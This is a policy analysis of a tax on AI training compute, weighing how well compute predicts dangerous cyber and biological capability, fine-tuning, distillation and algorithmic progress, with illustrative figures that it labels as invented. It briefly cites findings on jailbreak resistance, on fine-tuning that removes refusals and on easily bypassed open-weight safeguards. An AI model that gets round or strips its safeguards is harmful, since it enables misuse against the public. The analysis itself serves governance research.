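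Later evidence on cyberattacks suggests that general capability tracks dangerous capability less closely among the most capable models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models of 2026 were on average four months behind closed models, whose weights are private, in general capability, but its *Leading AI companies* puts the lag on its separate cyber index at six to seven months. Some of the difference may come from comparing an average over several months with a single model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has run cyber tests since 2023, also reports that the most capable models in its tests have consistently been closed.

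Developers also specialise their models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a test of repairing real software than its general capability score predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Coding skill helps with cyberattacks, so two models with the same general score could pose different cyber risks. A model built only for biology could be dangerous despite a low general score.

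The same model can also become more capable when its user spends more on running it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests of GPT-5.3 Codex by Lyptus Research. The model's time horizon on cyber tasks was 3.1 hours of human work with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A tax on training compute would be the same in both cases.

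### Safeguards and access

The expected harm from a dangerous capability depends on who can use it. Ren and colleagues tested how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Correlations between resistance and training compute ranged from −0.09 to −0.23, small enough to be due to chance in a sample of about 20 models. Hazardous knowledge rose with compute but resistance to misuse did not, so developers have to add that protection deliberately.

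Access matters at least as much. A developer can ban customers from a closed model or withdraw it, but loses that control once it publishes the weights. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. A somewhat weaker open-weight model may therefore be more dangerous than the leading closed one.

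The figures below are invented. Each model attracts 1,000 serious attempts at misuse, and each success causes $10 billion of damage. The closed model's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts.

| | Closed model | Same model, open weights | Weaker model, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Attempts that get past safeguards | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
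| Chance that each then succeeds | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected harm | $10m | $1,000m | $500m |
| Tax at $2m per 10^24 FLOP | $1,000m | $1,000m | $100m |

The weaker open model causes 50 times as much expected harm as the closed one but is taxed a tenth as much. The example leaves out the help that open models give defenders, which could narrow the difference in harm.

Nobody has measured how well dangerous capability predicts catastrophic harm, because there has been no AI catastrophe. But a rough calculation shows how quickly errors accumulate between compute and harm. If the relationships are linear and the errors at each step are independent, the correlations multiply. With correlations of 0.9 between compute and general capability, 0.85 between general and dangerous capability, and a guessed 0.5 between dangerous capability and harm, the overall correlation is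 0.38, and compute explains about 15 per cent of the variation in harm. For the invented frontier group, where the correlation between compute and general capability is only 0.27, compute explains about 1 per cent.

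## Dangerous models trained with little compute

Some of the models that worry biosecurity researchers took a hundredth as much compute to train as a frontier language model, or far less. They include specialised biology models and general models made with little compute from one that took much more. Their developers would pay very little under a flat compute tax, and nothing under a tax that exempted the first 10^26 FLOP.

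### What biological models would owe

Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. ESM3, which designs proteins, has 98 billion parameters and took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Biohub's *ESM3*. Evo 2, which works with DNA, has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA (*Foundation models in plant molecular biology*). The rule of thumb for language models gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule fits Evo 2 only roughly because the model has an unusual design, but Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* also puts its compute at about twice that of ESM3.

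The table uses the $2 million rate from the three-model example. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives the figures for the two smallest models, and Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives the figure for xTrimoPGLM-100B. For GPT-4.5, the table uses the lower of the estimates given earlier.

| Model | Trained mainly on | Training compute (FLOP) | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
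| ESM2-150M | Proteins | About 10^21 | $2,000 |
| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6 × 10^21 | $12,000 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | $1.2m |
| ESM3 | Proteins | Over 10^24 | Over $2m |
| Evo 2 | DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 | $4.4m |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Text | 3.6 × 10^25 | $72m |
| GPT-4.5 | Text | 3–6 × 10^26 | $600m–$1,200m |

The small biological model in the three-model example used about as much training compute as Evo 2, but its $200 million of expected harm is an invented figure, not an estimate for Evo 2.

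Most biological models are much smaller than these. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 biological models, nearly all released since September 2024 and most built at universities. Few developers report their training compute, but the reported figures run from 10^17 FLOP, on which the tax would be 20 cents, to 10^24 FLOP.

Even a small tax, far too low for a dangerous biological model, could stop a laboratory with little money from training a harmless one. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the compute for Evo 2 would cost about $1.5 million, so a $4.4 million tax would almost quadruple the cost. Epoch AI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run much higher, in the high millions of dollars, in which case the tax might add a quarter to the cost.

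### Compute and danger in biology

Scale helps biological models. Larger versions of ESM3 solved harder protein-design problems, according to Biohub, and xTrimoPGLM-100B beat a smaller protein model on most benchmark tasks. But Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities that someone could misuse. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov report that biological models scaled up quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards.

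Biological models also differ from each other much more than language models do. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as more specialised biological models, so they would owe about ten times as much tax regardless of which group was more dangerous. Halstead expects this variety to make compute a less reliable guide to risk in biology (*Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

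The best available ranking of these tools by danger comes from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They assessed 57 leading tools and rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that someone should follow up case by case (RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*). Outsiders cannot check whether the 13 Red tools used more compute than the other 44, because the index does not list the tools assessed (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*).

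A tax on compute could even be higher for safer models than for more dangerous ones. According to Epoch AI, only 1.4 per cent of biological models other than frontier language models have any documented safeguards. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 are among the few that do, because their developers left certain pathogen sequences out of the training data. Yet the tax would be higher for Evo 2 than for almost any other biological model. However, Epoch AI did not assess how well the safeguards work, and it warns that further training can undo this kind of filtering once the weights are public.

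### The 10^23 threshold and a biology rate

The lower reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, 10^23 operations, applied only to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". When Halstead wrote in 2024, only three publicly known models appeared to exceed the threshold: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. Analysts disagreed about whether the rule covered Galactica, a language model trained mostly on text, with some protein and gene data. Epoch AI thought it probably did not, because biology made up less than half of the model's training data.

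That disagreement matters little for a reporting requirement but would matter a great deal for a tax. In the example, the government needed a rate of $100 million per 10^24 FLOP to make the tax on the small biological model equal its expected harm. At that rate, the developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B would have owed $60 million. They trained it on a trillion protein tokens. If they had added 1.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text, most of the training data would no longer have been biological, and the standard rate would have applied to the whole run of 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP. The tax would have fallen to about $2.5 million, and the extra compute would have cost around $500,000 at 2024 prices.

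Epoch AI noticed a larger version of the same gap. A general model using 10^25 FLOP of training compute could be trained on every known protein sequence and still not count as primarily biological.

A better rule would charge the biology rate on the FLOP spent on biological sequences and the standard rate on the rest. Developers could then no longer lower their tax by padding the data with text. But an auditor would have to inspect the training data as well as count the compute, and the biology rate would not cover training on scientific papers, even if a model learned biology from them.

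The government would also have to decide how small a model to tax. Exempting the first 10^23 FLOP would spare most university projects. In early 2024, Epoch AI found just over a dozen models within a factor of ten of that threshold. The exemption would also spare any dangerous tool that needed less compute. Without the exemption, ProtBERT's developers would have owed $600,000, and hundreds of laboratories would have had to file returns. Even if the tax covered only the 57 tools in RAND's index, it would apply to more than three tools outside the Red group for every one inside it.

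Many of these tools also benefit people who never pay for them. Biohub reports that researchers at BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to spot dangerous variants of the COVID virus, and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Predicting which mutations help a virus evade immunity is also one of the abilities that led RAND to rate tools as Red. A laboratory that gives its model away has no revenue to cover the tax, so a $220 million bill would have prevented Evo 2 from being built.

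Instead of taxing a whole field, a government could ask experts to rate each tool. RAND is building a continuously updated version of its index, along with a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools, though it does not intend the calculator as a safety certificate. Halstead recommends that governments review the published literature rather than test the tools, because testing whether a tool can produce something dangerous might produce it. He would keep the results private so that they don't draw attention to dangerous work. A tax office would also have to keep its bills private, since a very high one would draw attention to the tool. A tax based on expert ratings of every tool would be a capability tax, and the FLOP count would add little to it.

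### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a smaller set of examples. It can teach the model a speciality or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. It takes little compute because the model has already learned most of what it needs for the new task. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The tax on that would be about $5,000, compared with a tax of $72 million on the original training run. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million (Pistillo and colleagues). That compute threshold is about 12,000 times the compute used in this example.

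Distillation means training a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher, by predicting the teacher's answers to a great many questions. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters generates 10 billion tokens of answers, and someone uses them to train a student with 8 billion parameters. Generating the answers takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and training the student takes 4.8 × 10^20. The tax would be $960 on the student's training, or about $41,000 if it also covered the teacher's answers. The student would usually start from an existing small model, such as Qwen3-8B. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates that Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its developer would have owed $3.4 million. Students tend to do best on the kinds of task their teacher demonstrated, so a student may have one of its teacher's dangerous abilities without matching it overall.

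Defenders of the tax can argue that the original developer has already paid for the harm from altered versions of its model, but that does little to deter the people who make them. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and ten people each make an altered version that adds $5 million of expected harm. The government could in principle add $50 million to the developer's bill, so that total tax equaled total harm. But the ten would pay none of that $50 million, and someone who expected to earn $100,000 from an altered version would still make it, because the tax on the fine-tuning would be only $5,000. The original developer could prevent the harm by keeping the weights private, but a tax on training compute gives it no reason to.

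A closed model's developer has some control over distillation too, since it can look for customers who collect the model's answers in bulk. A tax would encourage the developer to look harder if it covered models distilled from the developer's own, but not if it covered only the developer's training run.

The government could instead add the teacher's compute to the student's, as the broad count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would. The developer of a student of the frontier model in the three-model example would then owe $1,000 million, even if the student were harmless, which would end most distillation. With a credit for tax already paid by the teacher's developer, the student's developer would owe almost nothing, even for a dangerous model. In both cases, the tax wouldn't depend on how much the student adds to the risk. The version with a credit would still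 be useful when the teacher's developer had never paid the tax, for example because it trained the model abroad, but only if the tax office could find out which model's answers the student was trained on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of them has an independent way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold.

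Biologists often fine-tune existing models. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, 253 are fine-tuned versions of another model, and 58 of those derive from the ESM-2 family. A tax on new training runs would also not affect models that people already have. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that a year after the model's release, users had downloaded it more than 88,000 times from the code-sharing site GitHub, and had downloaded its training data more than 48,000 times.

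### How much of the risk a compute tax would miss

A tax can miss some dangerous models and still be worth having. In the three-model example, the biological model accounts for $200 million of the $1,250 million in expected harm, or 16 per cent. If the tax halved the expected harm from the frontier model, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm. Developers who moved into biology to avoid the tax would cancel that gain only if they raised the expected harm there from $200 million to $700 million.

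The real share of risk that a compute tax would miss depends partly on which catastrophe seems most likely. A model that only designs proteins cannot escape its developer's control and act on its own. Suppose that loss of control accounts for half of all catastrophic risk and biological weapons for 30 per cent, and that specialised tools are responsible for a third of the biological risk. A compute tax would then miss the 10 per cent of total risk that comes from these tools. Someone who worried only about biological weapons would put the figure at a third. Fine-tuned and distilled general models would add to both figures, and they could also contribute to cyberattacks and loss of control.

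Experts disagree about the biological risk. Peppin et al. (2025) reviewed the research on language models and biological tools and found little sign of an immediate risk from either, though they considered much of the research speculative or methodologically weak. Halstead thinks that most biological tools pose limited risks and that novices are unlikely to use them successfully. He worries more that some tools could help skilled people go beyond what is now possible. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that general models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. If so, more of the risk comes from models that a compute tax could cover. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, an account of a 2025 expert workshop, is more cautious, noting that scientists and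 policymakers don't fully understand how capable frontier models are in biology or how much harm they might enable.

It may not be possible to divide the risk between the two kinds of model. AI agents can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from the industry body Frontier Model Forum. Agents may therefore reduce the expertise a user needs. Suppose a tool alone adds $10 million of expected harm, an agent alone adds $40 million, and the two together add $200 million. The tool adds $10 million if the agent doesn't exist and $160 million if it does, so the tool's share of the $200 million could be anything from 5 to 80 per cent. This interaction slightly strengthens the case for a compute tax. If the tax stopped a developer from training the agent, it would prevent $190 million of the harm,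 even though it barely charged for the tool. But it would prevent much less if people could already download an agent nearly as good.

Other policies could cover some of what the tax misses. A RAND report of August 2026 recommends nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including protection for biological tools and datasets (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)). Halstead would require companies that make DNA to order to screen every request for dangerous sequences. This screening applies regardless of the compute used to train the customer's model. However, he expects future tools may be able to design agents that today's screening would not recognise.

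## How algorithmic progress erodes the tax, and whether the tax would speed it up

Algorithmic progress, like small models and altered copies, can make a dangerous capability cheaper to develop. Developers keep finding ways to build models of a given ability with fewer FLOP, so a tax rate that is right this year will be too low next year. A compute tax might even speed this up by giving developers another reason to look for such methods.

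### How researchers measure it

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP for some capability last year and need 10^26 now, progress was fivefold. The term covers better training data as well as better algorithms, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data accounts for much of the improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the two in small training runs, using model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. On what they call a naive reading, most of the improvement came from better data.

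Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they collect models whose training compute they know or can guess, and work out how much better the newer ones perform than their compute alone would predict. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, which measure how well each model predicted text. It estimates that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

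Ho, Denain and colleagues used the capability scale described earlier, which combines many benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). Their central figures are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give e^1.77, or about 6.

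This result depends heavily on k, which could be estimated from only three families of Llama models, of four models each. The Llama 2 models imply fourfold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold. Across the three families, the plausible range runs from no progress to a factor of 50.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic AI risk. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after one developer has reached it. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, he plotted the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold in an average weighted by his own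 judgment.

The individual results vary widely, with one score giving a factor of 2 and another a factor of 30,000. Scher gives an example of how this happens. xAI's Grok 3 reached one level with a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less, although nobody had invented a tenfold improvement that week. But removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowers the average only to 44 and leaves the median at 16. Scher's own best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

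He also compared two models from the same Chinese developer. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall 40-fold in a year.

Catching up to the frontier is easier than advancing it, partly because followers can train on a stronger model's answers. Scher includes these distilled models, while Ho, Denain and colleagues try to leave them out. For a tax, whether to include them depends on which compute the government counts. If it counts only the final training run, the estimate should include distillation, which reduces the compute needed to reach a capability. If it also counts the teacher model's compute, much of that reduction disappears.

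Mertens and colleagues found something similar in their 809 models. Methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over threefold a year. But the least compute any major developer used to reach one low score fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Because the score is low, this is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it shows how much less compute the most efficient follower can need than the average one.

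### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern components from a small model, measured how much more compute it then needed, and found that all the changes they tested together accounted for less than a factor of ten.

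Most of the missing improvement seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. In experiments, the LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data also matters more at scale. Altogether, the identified improvements amount to a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year.

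The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so the 352 figure is uncertain. The experiments also leave out progress since 2023, including reasoning models. But if the general pattern holds, small developers have gained much less from algorithmic progress than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues think the improvement at 10^16 FLOP may have been only 20-fold over the whole period.

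Epoch AI surveyed most of these estimates and gave a best guess of tenfold progress a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. It then checked that guess against two models. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so tenfold annual progress would make its methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, even though the two designs are not that different. Better data and gains from scale might explain the discrepancy, but Epoch AI isn't sure they are enough.

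Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates of three- or fourfold progress a year and argues that they measure different things. One measures the cost of running finished models, which mostly reflects distillation.

### What happens to the tax

The developer of the frontier model in the three-model example used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train it and owed $1,000 million, at $2 million per 10^24 FLOP. The table shows what a developer would owe for matching that model later at the same tax rate.

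| Annual fall in compute needed | Estimate | Tax after one year | Tax after two years | Time for the tax to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | $476m | $227m | 11.2 months |
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | $333m | $111m | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues | $167m | $28m | 4.6 months |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | $63m | $4m | 3.0 months |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | $17m | $0.3m | 2.0 months |

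Suppose a tax doubles the price of compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the cost of training a given model returns to its pre-tax level in 7.6 months. If they improve sixfold, it takes 4.6 months. The tax would still have some effect, because without it the cost would have halved over the same period. At the threefold rate, a developer with a fixed budget would reach every capability 7.6 months later. If its compute budget also grew fivefold a year, the delay would be only about three months.

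The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. On that trend, a developer that stays at the frontier would pay $1 billion in tax in the first year, $5 billion in the second and $25 billion in the third. But if expected harm grows in proportion to both compute and the quality of methods, it would rise 15-fold a year. The tax would cover all of the expected harm at first, a third of it after one year and a ninth after two.

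Cheaper chips also erode a tax set as a percentage of compute spending, though not a charge per FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together with algorithmic progress, this would cut the percentage tax on a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, or from $1,000 million to $66 million in two years.

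Dangerous training runs might eventually become too small to tax. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain AI, warns that compute-based rules would probably stop working if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. One A100 chip running at full speed for a year performs about 10^22 operations, a 50,000th of the frontier model's total. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in about ten years at a threefold improvement per year, six years at sixfold, and under three years at 60-fold. These estimates assume that methods improve as quickly for tiny training runs as for huge ones, but the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they don't.

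### Raising the rate to keep up

The obvious remedy is to raise the tax rate as methods improve, so that a follower would owe the same $1 billion for the same capability whenever it trained the model. With threefold progress a year, the rate would have to rise from $2 million per 10^24 FLOP to $6 million after one year and $18 million after two. With sixfold progress a year, it would have to reach $72 million after two years.

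Tripling the tax rate each year to offset algorithmic progress could greatly overcharge developers of benign models. The benign large model in the example used 10^26 FLOP, caused $50 million of expected harm and owed $200 million in tax. If its developer's methods also became three times as efficient each year, the developer could retrain the same model for the same tax. But if methods in its field did not improve, the tax on retraining it would rise to $1.8 billion within two years, while the expected harm stayed the same.

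Small developers are especially likely to be in that position. A 20-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 is only about 1.3-fold a year. If the tax rate rose 2.1-fold a year to match progress at large scale, a small developer's tax for the same model would grow 1.6-fold a year, or about tenfold in five years.

An exemption would at first spare university-scale biology models, but it would have to shrink as algorithms improve. With sixfold progress each year, an exemption of 10^26 FLOP would need to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, just above the compute used for the DNA model Evo 2. After three years it would be 4.6 × 10^23, and the tax would cover several of the biology models the exemption was meant to protect.

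The government would also need to estimate how fast algorithms improve. If it tripled the tax rate each year while algorithmic efficiency was rising sixfold, the charge for a given capability would be an eighth of the intended level after three years. If efficiency was rising only 2.1-fold a year, the charge would be nearly three times too high by then. Gundlach and colleagues add that the measured speed depends on which older method is the baseline. The same series of modern models seems to improve by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

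A regulator could avoid picking a growth rate by fixing the charge for a reference capability. Each year, it would set the tax per unit of compute by dividing that charge by the least training compute known to have produced the capability. But every developer that published an efficient method would then raise its own tax rate, so developers would probably publish less. The regulator would also have to test models for the reference capability, and if it did, it might as well base the tax on the test results.

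Existing law offers little guidance on adjusting for algorithmic progress. The European threshold can be raised or lowered, but Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula for doing so. He also cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP, which would keep the number of regulated models manageable as training runs grow. Algorithmic progress, however, is a reason to lower it.

### How soon the followers arrive

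A regulator would have little time to adjust the tax rate. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, according to the estimates given earlier, so an annual adjustment would often come after anyone could download a model about as good as the one that worried the government.

With threefold progress, the tax on matching the frontier model would still be about $690 million after four months. Followers might pay much less than that, since the length of their lag doesn't show how much compute they used. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, the two open-weight models mentioned earlier, each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, on which the tax would be $6 million. If a model of that size were as dangerous as the frontier model in the example, the correct rate would be 167 times higher, and no plausible annual adjustment would raise it that much in four months.

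A higher tax rate would not affect people who use a published model without modifying it, or open-weight developers in countries without the tax.

A capability may become less dangerous in those months if software companies use the leading model to fix flaws in their products before criminals get a similar model. The charge on followers should then fall somewhat, so a rate that kept it constant would be too high. This seems more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, since a software patch takes less time to develop than a vaccine.

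### When higher prices lead to inventions

John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. In 2012, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues modeled it in an economy with clean and dirty technologies. Research tends to go where the market is already large, so without government intervention inventors keep improving the dirty technology. A carbon tax combined with research subsidies can redirect them, and once the clean technology is good enough, the subsidies can end.

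The evidence from energy that higher prices encourage innovation is fairly strong. In a 2002 study of American energy technology patents from 1970 to 1994, David Popp found that a 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually increased patenting by about 3.5 per cent, with more than half of the effect coming within five years. In a 2016 study of car patents from 80 countries, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that when fuel prices were 10 per cent higher, companies filed roughly 10 per cent more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and about 6 per cent fewer for combustion engines. Companies that had specialised in combustion engines tended to keep working on them.

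Inventions that save fuel in response to a fuel tax also reduce the harm, because a car that burns less petrol emits less carbon per mile. Inventions that save training compute could lower a developer's tax bill without reducing the harm, as long-stroke engines did for motorists when Britain taxed cars by cylinder bore.

If AI researchers responded as strongly as the energy inventors Popp studied, doubling the price of compute would eventually increase efficiency research by about 28 per cent. If progress sped up in proportion, a threefold annual improvement would become about fourfold. It would become ninefold with the response Aghion and colleagues found for cleaner cars. However, patents are a loose measure of progress. Both studies also concern industries in which product development takes years, whereas AI developers can use a new method in their next training run.

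### DeepSeek and the chip controls

The closest case in AI is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built efficient models while the United States was restricting its access to chips. The controls began in October 2022 and tightened a year later. To comply with the first version, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a chip with slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s and released it in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments.

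DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1.

Some of DeepSeek's work fits the idea that scarcity made it efficient. Its engineers put a lot of effort into reducing the traffic between chips, which the H800 handled badly. But reducing that traffic doesn't reduce the number of FLOP, so it wouldn't have lowered what DeepSeek owed under a compute tax.

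The savings in FLOP are harder to attribute to the controls. Methods were already improving several-fold a year, and Epoch AI thinks that trend makes DeepSeek's success much less surprising, especially if it distilled other companies' models. The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B also makes DeepSeek look more efficient, because Llama used a lot of compute for its ability. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft, which had no trouble buying chips, got 60 times as much. Microsoft's models were mostly small and trained on synthetic data, so this doesn't show that Microsoft had better engineers, but it does show that a company can become very efficient without export controls.

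The controls also differ from a tax because they limited what DeepSeek could buy, whereas a tax would have let it buy as much as it could afford. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The case also drew attention because DeepSeek succeeded. To learn whether scarcity helps, researchers would have to compare all the Chinese laboratories under the controls, including those that ran short of chips and achieved little, with similar laboratories elsewhere.

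DeepSeek is better evidence about how methods spread. It published its weights and detailed descriptions of its techniques, so developers everywhere could use them, including those with plenty of chips.

### How much a tax would add

AI companies already have strong reasons to save compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that diminishing returns push the field to keep seeking efficiency gains, because each further improvement through scale alone takes much more compute. More efficient methods also let a company train a better model with the chips it has, which may be worth more than any tax saving.

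The extra incentive a tax gives developers to improve their algorithms depends on how much they cut back on compute. A developer buys compute until the last FLOP is worth what it costs. A method that is 1 per cent more efficient is like getting 1 per cent more compute free, so it is worth about 1 per cent of what the developer spends on compute, including tax. Suppose a developer spends $1,000 million on compute and a tax then doubles the price.

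| Response to the tax | Spending on compute, including tax | Value of a 1% efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the same amount | $2,000m | $20m |
| Buys half as much | $1,000m | $10m |
| Buys a quarter as much | $500m | $5m |

Before the tax, the gain was worth $10 million. The tax therefore gives the developer more reason to look for efficient methods only if it keeps buying more than half as much training compute as before. If it buys exactly half, its incentive is unchanged, and if it buys less, its incentive shrinks. Drivers cut back little when fuel prices rise, so fuel easily meets this condition, which may be why energy prices have had such a clear effect on patents. Critics can't easily claim both that a compute tax would stop much valuable training and that it would greatly increase the reward for efficiency.

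The calculation applies to small improvements and a flat rate. If the rate rose with scale, a large developer would gain more from reducing its FLOP count, because its last FLOP would be taxed at the highest rate. A tax on training alone would also shift research effort toward saving FLOP in training and away from making finished models cheap to run. Developers would also spend more on data, which already costs OpenAI and Anthropic billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI.

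### Efficiency research uses compute too

A tax can make efficiency research more expensive while making its results more valuable. Researchers find better methods partly by trying them in training runs, and a method that works in a small run may fail in a large one. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI, reports that the biggest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues likewise expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

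Suppose a programme of efficiency research uses $200 million of compute and $100 million of staff time. A tax that doubles the price of compute raises the programme's cost from $300 million to $500 million if it covers experiments, but not at all if it covers only final training runs. A tax on final runs alone would therefore reward developers for finding efficient methods without taxing the experiments needed to find them. The best version of the tax would count all upstream compute to prevent avoidance, which also makes it less likely to speed up efficiency research.

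Scarce compute could also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit on compute, developers might produce algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This kind of progress would undermine a compute tax the most, because it would help developers whose training runs are too small to tax.

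### When the tax would raise the risk

Suppose a tax halves a developer's compute, and that without the tax, methods would have become three times as efficient each year. The table shows the developer's effective compute (its FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) as a share of what it would have been without the tax.

| Annual improvement under the tax | After one year | After two years | After five years |
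|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 42% | 35% | 20% |
| 3-fold | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.3-fold | 55% | 61% | 81% |
| 4-fold | 67% | 89% | 211% |

If the tax permanently raised progress from threefold to fourfold a year, the developer would overtake where it would have been without the tax in less than two and a half years. A permanent speedup is unlikely, because by the earlier calculation a tax that halves compute does not increase the reward for efficiency, and extra research brings diminishing returns as the easy improvements run out. A temporary speedup is more plausible. If experiments become scarce enough to slow progress to 2.5-fold a year, the developer falls further behind its untaxed level each year.

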